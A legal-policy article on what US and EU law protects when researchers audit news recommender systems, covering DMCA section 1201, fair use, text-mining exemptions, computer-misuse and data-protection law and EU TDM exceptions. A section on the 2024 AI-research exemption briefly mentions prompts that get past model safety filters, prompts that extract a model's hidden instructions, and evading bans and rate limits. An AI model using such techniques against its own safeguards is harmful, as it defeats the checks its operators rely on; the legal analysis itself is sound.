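# Safe harbours for researchers who audit news recommender systems: what US and EU law protects

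## What a news recommender audit needs and who can be sued over it

A news recommender is software that selects and orders news for a reader. It may fill the front page of a newspaper's app, the list of further stories at the foot of an article, or the news in a social feed. Most recommenders work by prediction. The software learns from records of past reading which readers tend to choose which stories, scores the available stories for the current reader, and shows the highest scorers. Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2023), in *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems*, call these stages learning, prediction and recommendation.

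In news, the score usually estimates the chance of a click. Scholars of law and journalism have objected to this for a decade, because ranking by expected clicks can displace stories an editor would want the public to see. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) describe a wide gap between the recommenders these critics ask for, which would show readers a broader range of topics and viewpoints, and the ones engineers build and test.

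At a 2019 workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues called for a safe harbour for academic research with industry data. They later divided the organisations that run news recommenders into three kinds (Bernstein et al., 2020). A publisher, such as an online newspaper, recommends mostly its own stories. An aggregator, such as Google News or Apple News, arranges stories from many outlets but writes none. A social platform, such as Facebook or YouTube, mixes news with everything else its users post. These differences matter in law because a newspaper owns most of what it shows, an aggregator shows articles that belong to other companies, and a platform's feed is full of personal data about the people who wrote the posts.

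An audit tests a recommender against some standard, such as how much political news it shows or whether it treats left-wing and right-wing outlets alike. In an outside audit, the researcher uses only what anyone can see or collect without the firm's help. The researcher might count stories by hand, scrape pages (collect them with a program), run test accounts with invented interests, or ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies what appears on their screens. In a company-data audit, the researcher works from records that the firm supplies.

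In a much-discussed outside audit of Apple News, the Media Research Center, a conservative US watchdog group, looked at 620 stories from January 2026. According to Fox News, 440 came from outlets rated as left-leaning, 180 from centrist outlets and none from right-leaning ones. The group did not need Apple's agreement to count the stories, but the count doesn't show whether editors or software chose them. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) repeats the group's own contrast between Apple News and the aggregators that pick featured stories by algorithm, so the figures may describe Apple's editors more than its software. AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) blames the group's research methods for the pattern.

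To judge the range of viewpoints that readers meet, Bernstein and colleagues want the articles themselves, any labels the firm has attached to them (with an account of how it did the labelling), a representative sample of what users did, and data on exactly how and in what context the recommender presented each story. The records should cover enough time that one unusual week does not decide the result, and several news organisations should supply data for the same period.

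### Exposure, clicks and the impression log

The hardest item on that list for outsiders to get is the record of presentation, or impression log, which records every item shown to a reader, including those not clicked. Pérez Maurera and colleagues distinguish contextual logs, which tie each click to the list of stories it came from, from logs that keep lists and clicks apart. Only contextual logs let an auditor see which stories a reader passed over when choosing one.

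Two invented apps show why this matters. App A receives 1,000 visits and shows ten items each time, so its readers see 10,000 items. One item in ten is hard news, meaning politics, the economy and public affairs. Readers click on 20% of the hard news and 5% of the rest. On App B, three items in ten are hard news, and readers click on 5% of everything.

| Invented app | Type of story | Items shown | Click rate | Clicks | Share of items shown | Share of clicks |
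|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hard news | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 10% | 31% |
| A | Everything else | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 90% | 69% |
| B | Hard news | 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 30% | 30% |
| B | Everything else | 7,000 | 5% | 350 | 70% | 70% |

App B shows three times as much hard news as app A, but an auditor with only click records would conclude that the two recommenders behave alike, because hard news makes up 31% of clicks in A and 30% in B. A's readers see only one slot of hard news, but they are four times as likely to click on it as on anything else. Anyone who thinks recommenders deprive the public of serious news has a case against A and hardly any against B, but could not establish this from the click records.

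Gaps of this size occur in real logs. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of records from a mobile news app, covering 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The largest category among the recommended items made up 37% of them, while the largest category among the clicks made up 69%. Part of that gap arises because a few clicks will look less varied than a long list of recommendations, whatever the reader's tastes. When Park reduced each reader's recommendations to match their number of clicks, much of the difference in variety disappeared, though the clicks were still more concentrated.

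The app recorded the lists that its recommender generated but did not confirm that a given story reached the screen, so even this was not quite an impression log. Most reading also happened outside the recommender. Of the clicks that Park could compare with that day's list, only 11% were on stories in the list. Only the platform's authorised staff could open the raw logs.

Outside auditors have little public data to work with. Of the four public datasets that researchers use most to build news recommenders, van Drunen and Vrijenhoek found that only Microsoft's MIND and the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet's EB-NeRD include articles readers did not click. *EB-NeRD* (2024) covers 1.1 million users and 38 million logs from six weeks in the spring of 2023. Each log lists the articles shown to a reader on one visit and the ones the reader clicked. But Ekstra Bladet shuffled each list to remove the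 effect of position. This suits engineers training a new system, but an auditor cannot tell which story was at the top. Ekstra Bladet also chose weeks without an election. In MIND, user IDs reset after 24 hours, so nobody can follow a reader from one week to the next. To answer the questions auditors most want to ask, somebody has to collect new data or persuade a firm to release it, and both carry legal risk.

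### Who can bring a claim

| Who is exposed | Legal ground | What sets it off in an audit | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Breach of terms of service | Scraping, or opening test accounts, where the user contract forbids it | The operator of the site |
| Researcher | Computer-misuse law | Getting past a login or block, or carrying on after the operator withdraws permission | The operator; prosecutors |
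| Researcher | Copyright | Storing copies of articles and photographs | Publishers and other owners |
| Researcher | Anti-circumvention rule | Bypassing a technical lock that controls access to copyrighted works | Copyright owners; possibly the firm that runs the lock |
| Researcher | Data protection | Collecting posts, comments or reading habits of identifiable people | Regulators; the people concerned |
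| Firm | Data protection | Releasing readers' records | Regulators; readers |
| Firm | Copyright in third-party articles | Passing on text that the firm only licenses | The outlets that own it |
| Firm | Confidentiality | Revealing partners' contract terms or trade secrets | Business partners |
| Firm | Enforcement or lawsuits over the findings | Results that contradict what the firm tells its users | Consumer regulators; users |

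The contract claim is often weaker than it looks. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) explains that under US law an operator generally has to prove a valid agreement, a breach and resulting damage. Courts are sceptical of terms that bind a visitor merely for browsing. Damage is even harder to prove against researchers, because they do not compete with the site. When X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped public posts, the court found no harm because anyone could already read the posts. Researchers who use test accounts are in a worse position, because opening an account normally requires clicking to accept the terms.

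Liability under computer-misuse law depends on whether access is restricted. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids access to a computer "without authorization", and Brown and colleagues report that courts have not applied it to pages open to the public. But an operator can withdraw authorization. In Facebook's case against Power Ventures, a company that reached Facebook through its users' own accounts, the violation began only when the company continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses. An auditor who receives such a letter halfway through a study therefore faces a different risk from the one the university's lawyers approved.

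Test accounts carry a risk of fraud liability, which the usual list omits. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) describe this risk in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*. While planning a study of online age checks, they dealt with the question of unauthorised access, then found that feeding the systems false information might count as fraud. The US wire-fraud statute is a criminal law, and an account in the name of a reader who does not exist is a deception, however mild. It is unclear whether a prosecutor would ever bring such a case against an auditor, but Xiao and colleagues point out that governments may have a motive when the research touches on politics.

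The anti-circumvention rule, section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), bans bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had copy protection in mind, but firms now invoke the rule against scrapers. Google sued SerpApi, which scrapes its search results, for getting round SearchGuard, a test that a person's browser passes without the person noticing and that automated software typically fails. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in July 2026. According to *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026), the judge held that the rule does not cover results containing no copyrighted material, and that Google had not shown that it ran SearchGuard with the copyright owners' authority. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports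 that Google lost again in November, with 21 days to amend its complaint.

This gives auditors little reassurance. Google's claim failed because it lacked the necessary authority, but a newspaper that restricts access to its own articles would not face that obstacle, because it owns the copyright. The courts also disagree. On 31 July a judge in Manhattan let most of Reddit's suit against SerpApi go ahead. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) describes the case as concerning Reddit posts taken from Google's results. SerpApi sells what it scrapes, and neither case involved an academic.

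Ordinary copyright matters because a person or program has to read the articles to decide which are hard news or which side they favour, and that usually means keeping copies. News publishers pursue copying when they think a business depends on it. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and a group of regional papers accused the software company Brave of copying articles and selling them to AI developers. A researcher who stores a few thousand articles is doing the same kind of copying, though they are a much less tempting target.

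Copyright also limits what data firms can release. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek note that the Brazilian dataset Globo was released without article text because of licensing problems. It gives only an ID number, a category code and a string of numbers computed from the text for each article. MIND and the Norwegian dataset Adressa give web addresses in place of text, and by May 2025 those no longer worked. An auditor can count the clicks on a category but can't tell from the data what the articles said.

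Data protection law applies to both the researcher and the firm that supplies the data. Brown and colleagues warn that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can bind an American university that tracks the behaviour of people in the EU. The researcher needs a legal basis for using the data and normally has to inform the people concerned. The GDPR relaxes several of these duties for research, but the researcher has to show that the safeguards are adequate. A firm that releases an impression log also has to justify the release, which puts readers' privacy at risk because a few months of someone's reading can reveal their politics.

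An audit's findings can also draw a regulator's attention. On 11 February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about the Media Research Center's allegations. He asked for a review of whether Apple's selection of articles matched its terms of service and what it tells consumers, and told Cook to "take corrective action swiftly" if it did not, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Ferguson accepted that the FTC is not the "speech police" but claimed authority over material misrepresentations and omissions. In December the group's president pressed the FTC to open an investigation, according to *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (Cornelio, 2026), published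 on the group's own site. All this followed from a count of stories made without Apple's involvement, so a company lawyer will ask what a regulator could do with six months of the firm's own logs.

### Exemptions, safe harbours, immunities and access rights

Legislators have four main devices for dealing with these risks, though people often use their names loosely. A research exemption takes certain acts of research outside a legal prohibition, so a researcher who copies an article for analysis does not infringe. A safe harbour removes a specified liability from anyone who meets stated conditions, such as storing data securely or warning the firm before publication. Anyone who fails to meet a condition loses that protection. An immunity bars claims against a class of people, here researchers, over a class of conduct. It can be unconditional, but an immunity with conditions works as a safe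 harbour. An access right obliges a firm to supply data.

None of these is strictly a licence, which is permission from whoever holds the right. A newspaper, for example, can charge a university for permission to copy its archive, or refuse it. Exemptions, safe harbours and immunities need nobody's consent, because they remove a claim that the newspaper would otherwise have. But they do not give researchers data. A researcher whom no one could sue on any ground in the table still could not make Apple release an impression log or stop it from closing a test account.

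An access right creates a duty to provide data, while the other legal measures remove claims against the researcher. It does not by itself protect the person who receives the data, so a researcher who obtains readers' records this way must still handle them as the GDPR requires. Each measure also covers only the claims named in its text, so an exemption from copyright may not defeat a claim for breach of the terms of service.

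People who want more audits, or safer ones, disagree about where the law should act. Some would exempt the research from copyright, so that auditors could copy articles and in some cases bypass the technical protections on them. Others would give researchers immunity from the operator's claims, above all those under contract and computer-misuse law, when the study serves the public and treats personal data with care. The Dagstuhl group would protect firms that share data, because it believes that companies hold the best evidence and that legal uncertainty keeps them from releasing it. The EU has gone furthest towards compelling firms to share data, through the Digital Services Act's researcher-access rules for the largest platforms. Still others would let firms and researchers agree by contract on what data is shared, at what price and with what limits on its use.

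## Copyright and digital-lock exemptions in the United States

American lawyers know the phrase "safe harbour" mainly from copyright. Section 512 of the DMCA, which Congress passed in 1998, protects online services from damages when their users post infringing material. A video site that hosts a pirated film keeps its protection if it did not know about the film, takes it down promptly once the owner sends a proper notice, names an agent to receive such notices and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. The site also must not profit directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control. In return, copyright owners got a way to have material taken down without going to court.

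Section 512 does not help an auditor, because it protects hosts from liability for material their users chose, and a university that copies 5,000 newspaper articles onto its own server chose those articles itself. People who want copyright law to make room for research rely instead on fair use and on exemptions from section 1201, the anti-circumvention rule. Their case is good in principle, because an auditor copies articles to count and classify them, and nobody reads the auditor's copy instead of the newspaper. An exemption also needs no new regulator, and the United States has granted exemptions from section 1201 every three years since 2000.

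### How section 1201 works

Section 1201 bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Circumventing includes decrypting the work, or avoiding or bypassing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if a user ordinarily has to supply information, or go through some process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password meets this definition, but much of the litigation over scraping is about whether weaker defences do.

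A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 in damages for each act of circumvention, so if a court counted 10,000 page loads as separate acts, the minimum would be $2 million. The court must waive the damages if a non-profit university shows that it had no reason to think it was breaking the law. If a journalist or a campaign group shows the same, the court may reduce or waive the damages but does not have to.

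Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into the statute, and three of them concern technical research:

- Reverse engineering: someone with the right to use a program may bypass its locks to learn what they need to make another program work with it.
- Encryption research: someone who lawfully obtained an encrypted work may break the encryption to study its flaws, after making a good-faith effort to get permission.
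- Security testing: a tester may look for security flaws in a computer system with the authorisation of its owner or operator.

A recommender audit fits none of these exemptions. The auditor wants to know which stories readers see, which is unrelated to compatibility or encryption. The exemption for authorised testing does not help either, because an auditor with the firm's permission would not need to circumvent its digital locks.

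For everyone else there is the three-yearly rulemaking. The Register of Copyrights, who runs the US Copyright Office, collects petitions and evidence, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, and recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts them for three years. Petitioners carry the burden of proof. According to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), they have to show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The Register also weighs five factors:

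- whether copyrighted works are available for use;
- whether they are available for archives, preservation and education;
- how the ban affects criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research;
- how circumvention would affect the market for the works;
- anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

The Librarian can lift the ban on the act of circumvention, but the statute gives no power to lift the separate bans on supplying circumvention tools, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). An exempted auditor who wrote a program to get past a lock could therefore violate those bans by giving it to 500 volunteers. Most browser extensions used in audits avoid this problem because they copy what is already on the volunteer's screen.

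### What fair use covers

Fair use is the general American exception to copyright. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. An audit's purpose favours fair use, as does the largely factual nature of news. Auditors usually copy whole articles, which counts against them, but in 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that it was fair use for Google to copy entire books to build a search index. The effect on the market is the weakest part of an auditor's case, because a publisher that licenses its archive for text mining can argue that every unlicensed copy costs it a fee.

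Fair use is a defence to a claim of copying, but courts disagree about whether it helps against a claim of circumvention. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit required a link between the circumvention and copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). Many of the largest platforms are based in California, so an auditor could face liability for breaking a digital lock to copy an article even if the copying itself is lawful.

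The rulemaking exists to deal with that gap, so the Register must consider whether a proposed use is likely to be fair before recommending an exemption. Her conclusion does not bind a court. The exemptions cover only non-infringing uses, so a publisher could still sue an exempted researcher for copying and argue that the use was not fair.

### The text-mining exemptions

Authors Alliance (2020), with a library group and the American Association of University Professors, asked the Copyright Office to let researchers bypass the digital locks on electronic books and films for text and data mining. The Librarian of Congress adopted two exemptions in 2021, one for literary works and one for motion pictures. Researchers have since used them to study banned books and the portrayal of gender, race and guns in films from 1980 to 2022, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking*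 (2024).

The literary exemption covers written works distributed electronically, including news articles. It excludes computer programs and compilations made specifically for text mining. The film exemption covers DVDs, Blu-ray discs and films available for download. Neither exemption covers photographs or streaming-only video, and social feeds contain a lot of both.

Only a researcher affiliated with an accredited non-profit college or university, or a student or IT employee working at that researcher's direction, may break the digital lock. The Media Research Center could not have used the exemption for its study of Apple News, and a newspaper could not use it to investigate a rival's app.

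The condition on lawful copies is the hardest for news audits to meet. The university must own a lawfully acquired copy of each work, or hold a licence to it "without a time limitation on access". A library can meet this condition by buying a newspaper's digital archive outright, but apparently not by subscribing annually to the newspaper's website, because its access ends with the subscription. Recommenders mostly select from recent stories, and few universities hold permanent copies of those.

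Until 2024, researchers could view the works only to verify their findings. Scholars told the Copyright Office that some projects required them to read and annotate the material first, and the Register agreed. The rule now allows viewing "solely to conduct text and data mining research or teaching". Auditors need this because they usually have to label a sample of articles by hand before software can label the rest. Researchers may use AI tools for the analysis but may not use the exemption to collect training data for generative AI.

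The university must also keep the collection secure, using either measures agreed with all interested copyright owners or the measures it uses for its own highly confidential information. An owner who reasonably believes the collection contains their work may ask what the measures are, and since 2024 the owner's trade association may ask too.

The main dispute in 2024 was over sharing. The 2021 rule let researchers at other universities use a collection only to collaborate on the project or replicate it. Authors Alliance and its partners wanted universities to be able to share copies for new projects. The News Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, joined the film and music industries in opposing the change. The Register allowed new projects but not the sharing of copies, so a researcher from another non-profit university can now log in to the collection on the host's server but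 cannot download from it. The exemptions otherwise remain largely the same, according to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The change is useful for news research because several teams could test rival definitions of political balance on one archive without each building its own.

### The security-research exemption

The security-research exemption covers computer programs and does not require a university post. The researcher must either work on a lawfully acquired device or have authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer system. The work must be solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, and must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm. The researcher must use the results primarily to make that class of devices or its users safer, and must not use or keep the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.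 The exemption is "not a safe harbor from, or defense to," liability under other laws, expressly including the CFAA.

An auditor who takes apart a news app on their own phone meets the device condition but probably not the purpose condition. A recommender that ranks political news low may be working as its owner intended, which is hard to call a security flaw. The ranking also tends to happen on the firm's servers, where the auditor would need the firm's authorisation.

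### Why the Register refused an exemption for AI research

In the 2024 round, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters broadened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which included studying discriminatory, infringing and otherwise harmful outputs. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that they did not want the exemption limited to security or safety. The research resembled a recommender audit in that outsiders wanted to test a firm's system for effects on the public, on the firm's servers and without its permission.

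Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, agreed that the research was valuable and probably non-infringing. She found that all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers if anyone had a viable copyright claim against them. But she refused the exemption because she did not believe that section 1201 was the obstacle to their work.

She gave two reasons. First, the researchers were working on closed systems that other people controlled. Second, an exemption from section 1201 would not stop a firm from suspending their accounts, refusing their payments or changing the model halfway through a study. One of the supporters' own papers conceded that legal safe harbours do not prevent account suspensions.

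Perlmutter also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. A login is a standard example of an access control, but they planned to log in with valid credentials, if necessary by opening a new account after a ban. Most district courts have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. Rate limits cap how fast a user can send requests, but do not require any information or process to gain access. Some researchers got round them by switching internet addresses. On this she cited *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), where the court found that a site's block on traffic from certain providers did not effectively control access, because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers. She took a similar view of safety filters, since a cleverly worded prompt goes through the same filter as any other prompt.

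The evidence of harm did not persuade Perlmutter either. The image generator Midjourney had banned a researcher who was studying whether it reproduced copyrighted images, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. None of the supporters named a study abandoned for fear of section 1201. This standard is hard to meet because researchers who give up rarely leave a record of it, and those who carry on after a ban show that the law did not stop them. Perlmutter said that specific legal threats were not strictly necessary, but she gave weight to the lack of any concrete example because a claim seemed so unlikely to succeed.

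NTIA would have granted an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and rate limits, but thought that a prompt designed to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as circumvention. It also believed academics who said the law had a chilling effect. Some objected that terms of service would block the research anyway, and NTIA had a good answer. Breaching a contract may carry less liability than violating section 1201, so removing the larger threat helps even if the smaller one remains. This does not address Perlmutter's point about firms closing accounts.

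She argued, among other things, that an exemption could do harm by implying that researchers without one were breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning behind the refusal "actually good news" because the Office had said that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. But judges do not have to follow the Office's opinion.

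### Lawsuits over defences against scraping

Companies have since asked judges to treat several kinds of defence against scraping as digital locks. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI in 2025. Its section 1201 claim concerned robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages it wants automated visitors to leave alone. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed that claim in December 2025 because the file does nothing to keep crawlers out, and compared it to a sign asking people not to walk on the grass. The ruling did not end Ziff Davis's claims that OpenAI had infringed its copyrights.

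SearchGuard, the system at issue in Google's and Reddit's suits against SerpApi, withholds search results from programs that fail its test. Google's claim has so far failed, largely for lack of the copyright owners' authority, while most of Reddit's case is going ahead. Neither suit has reached a final judgment on whether a test that screens out bots is a digital lock. In a preliminary ruling in 2007, though, a federal court in California treated Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, as the kind of digital lock known as an access control.

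These rulings suggest that the Register's 2024 analysis is too reassuring for researchers who scrape. She had little evidence about switching internet addresses and did not consider the bot tests that many news sites and platforms use.

### Would a petition for recommender audits succeed?

If a university team asked for an exemption to audit news recommenders, the reasons given in 2024 would affect its request very differently depending on which barrier it wanted to bypass.

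| Barrier | Is getting past it circumvention? | What an exemption would add |
|---|---|---|
| Login, using a test account | Probably not, if the credentials are valid | Almost nothing |
| Rate limit or blocked internet address | Probably not, on the Register's reasoning | Little |
| robots.txt | No, according to the *Ziff Davis* ruling | Little |
| Test that screens out bots | Disputed | Protection from a serious claim |
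| Paywall, without a subscription | Probably, if the auditor defeats the login | Protection, but the Office is unlikely to grant it |
| Encryption on an app on the auditor's own phone | Probably, if it protects the app's code | Protection from a serious claim |
| Impression log on the firm's server | Possibly, if the auditor breaks in | Nothing usable, since a break-in would still violate computer-misuse law |

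A petition about logins or rate limits would fail for the same reasons as in 2024. A petition about tests for bots would have a better chance, because such a test puts the visitor through a process and the suits against SerpApi give researchers the objective reason for fear that Perlmutter found missing. The team would still need evidence that section 1201 had stopped or damaged actual audits, and it would have to explain how an exemption would help if the site could still close the team's accounts.

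It would also have to address an objection that Perlmutter raised but did not decide. She had "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on servers they had no right to access, partly because the owners would bear the cost. The objection is stronger for a chatbot, where every answer uses expensive computing power, than for a newspaper's front page, which anyone may visit in the ordinary way and where a modest audit costs the publisher little.

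The most promising petition may be one to let readers, or researchers acting for them, unlock the records that a news app keeps on the readers' own phones. The Office has been fairly willing to help people get at data on devices they own. In 2024 it recommended an exemption that lets vehicle owners, or people acting for them, access, store and share the operational data their vehicles generate. The trade publication DOTmed reports that the 2021 exemption for repairing medical devices allowed people to bypass locks on "error logs, configuration files, and other unprotected works". A similar exemption for news apps would avoid the problem of other people's servers, but it would yield only what reached those phones, so an auditor would need many volunteers to learn how the recommender treats readers in general.

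### The 2027 round

Petitions for new exemptions to take effect by October 2027 were due by 24 August 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office reviewed 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and published its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. The Register intends to recommend renewing all of them except the exemption for medical-device repair, whose opponents raised enough doubt to require a full review. The text-mining and security-research exemptions should therefore continue until October 2030.

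The U.S. Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions, along with the contested renewal, into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents must file theirs by 22 February 2027, and replies to opponents are due by 22 March 2027. The Office's overview names only Class 8, on software repair, so it does not show whether any class covers research on AI or platforms. No current exemption covers such research. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists text mining and security research but has no entry for testing AI systems or recommenders.

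This timetable works poorly for audits. A team that runs into a new kind of lock in December 2026 has missed the deadline and, on the usual schedule, would have to wait for the exemptions that take effect in October 2030, after another presidential election. In 2024 the Librarian called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues" raised by new technology, and urged Congress to work on them with the Copyright Office and other agencies.

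### What copyright exemptions leave untouched

Even a generous exemption would not give auditors the record they most need, the impression log, which lists the stories an app showed each reader, when it showed them and in what position. These entries are facts, and copyright protects expression, not facts, so the log has little or no copyright protection. Auditors cannot get the log because it is on the firm's server, which has very little to do with copyright law.

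Contracts are a more immediate problem for researchers who have the material. In *Restricting Innovation*, Samberg and Hansen (2024) describe how publishers use contracts to limit researchers' use of AI tools on scholarly works. A newspaper could put the same terms in an archive licence. A university that agreed not to run a language model on the archive could then be liable for breach of contract even if it complied with the text-mining exemption. The American exemptions override no such terms, although EU law overrides some. At the 2024 hearings, a lawyer for the entertainment industry said that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations", and the Register did not claim otherwise.

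The exemptions also leave privacy claims intact, because those claims belong to readers and commenters, not copyright owners. An exemption that lets a researcher store an article does not permit the researcher to keep the comments below it with the commenters' names. The text-mining exemption applies only to copies that a university already owns or has licensed, so the university cannot use it to force a newspaper to sell its archive.

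## Copyright research exemptions in the European Union

In 2019 the EU put two permanent exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) into its Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the Copyright Directive), so European auditors do not have to petition for an exemption every three years. The directive defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information. Software that labels thousands of news articles by viewpoint fits that definition.

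Copyright exceptions matter more in the EU than in the US because EU law has no general fair-use defence. A university that copies articles has to find a specific exception that covers the copying. Member states also write directives into their own law, so the rules have 27 national versions, and some of the differences affect audits.

### Articles 3 and 4

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
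| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions (such as libraries and archives), for scientific research | Anyone, for any purpose |
| Access required | Lawful | Lawful |
| Can the rightsholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No | Yes |
| How long copies may be kept | As long as research needs them, including to verify results, if stored securely | As long as the mining needs them |
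| Does it cover software code? | No | Yes |

To opt out of Article 4, a rightsholder must reserve its rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", which for online content means in a machine-readable form. Many news publishers have done this to keep AI developers away, but the reservation also blocks anyone else who relies on Article 4, such as a newspaper investigating a rival's recommender. A university can ignore the reservation because it can rely on Article 3, which has no opt-out.

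Neither exception helps a group that saves copies of stories and has people sort them by hand, since that involves no automated analysis.

### Who counts as a research organisation

The Copyright Directive defines research organisations as universities, research institutes and any other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. The body must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. The Digital Services Act (DSA) later borrowed this definition for its researcher-access rules. Germany also extends its version of the directive's Article 3 to individual researchers with no commercial purpose.

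The main litigation over this definition concerns LAION, a German non-profit association that publishes a free dataset for training image generators. Each of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries pairs a link to an image with a description. To build it, LAION took links from an older American dataset, downloaded the images and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It kept the links and descriptions that passed, but no images. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded a preview of a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency whose website banned bots. Kneschke sued over that one copy. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reprints an account of the dispute by Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

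A Hamburg court dismissed Kneschke's suit against LAION in September 2024, relying only on the German version of Article 3, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. On 10 December 2025 the appeal court upheld the dismissal and found that the German version of Article 4 also protected LAION, because the agency had written its ban on bots in ordinary prose and Kneschke had not shown that machines could read such a ban in 2021.

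The appeal court also interpreted research broadly, holding that building the dataset was applied research because LAION had followed a methodical, verifiable process aimed at producing future knowledge. AI companies could also use the dataset, but as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* explains, this did not count against LAION because those companies had no decisive influence over LAION. On that reasoning, an audit team that builds a labelled collection of articles is doing research even before it publishes any findings, and a non-profit with no university affiliation may qualify.

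The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of mining. This point matters to auditors because their software also labels articles one at a time. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said the court would have to refer any open questions of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice. Within a week, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to do so. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. If the judges refer the case, a final answer is probably more than a year away.

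### Lawful access, contracts and locks

Article 3 applies only to works that the researcher can lawfully access. Under the directive's preamble, lawful access covers open-access material, subscriptions, anything freely available online, and access through "other lawful means". Senftleben, Szkalej and Valk (2026), in *Towards a Digital Knowledge Act*, list several questions that this wording leaves open, such as whether an interlibrary loan counts, and whether access has to last for the whole project or only until the researcher has made the copies. The three work at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), and COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for wider user rights, funded the study.

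They also ask whether a crawler must avoid pages that someone posted without the owner's permission. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave a partial answer on 3 November 2026 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports his view that Article 4 generally permits companies to train AI on protected works, but not to take those works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The Court often follows such opinions but does not have to.

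Kacper Szkalej, a co-author of the IViR study, has written about a paradox in the lawful access requirement. Publishers cannot forbid researchers to mine their works, but they decide who gets access and on what terms. A publisher can therefore hinder mining without forbidding it, by raising the price, offering a smaller catalogue in some countries, or making users view an archive one page at a time.

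Article 7 of the directive makes any contract term that conflicts with Article 3 unenforceable. If a library signs a newspaper licence that bans text mining, its researchers may still mine the newspaper. Lawmakers included this rule because universities normally get access by contract, and publishers could otherwise cancel the exception by adding a standard clause to every licence.

In practice the protection is weaker. Some licences choose American law and American courts, and one person interviewed by Senftleben and colleagues said that legal experts disagree about whether the EU exception still applies under such licences. Publishers also monitor downloads and can automatically cut off access for an entire campus. In a 2024 survey by Erickson and Stobo, heavy downloading accounted for 46% of reported suspensions and text mining for another 11%. In one case, researchers asked publishers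 about text mining, were refused, and abandoned the project. In 2024 the US Register of Copyrights looked for an example of this kind and found none, though she was asking about digital locks, not licences.

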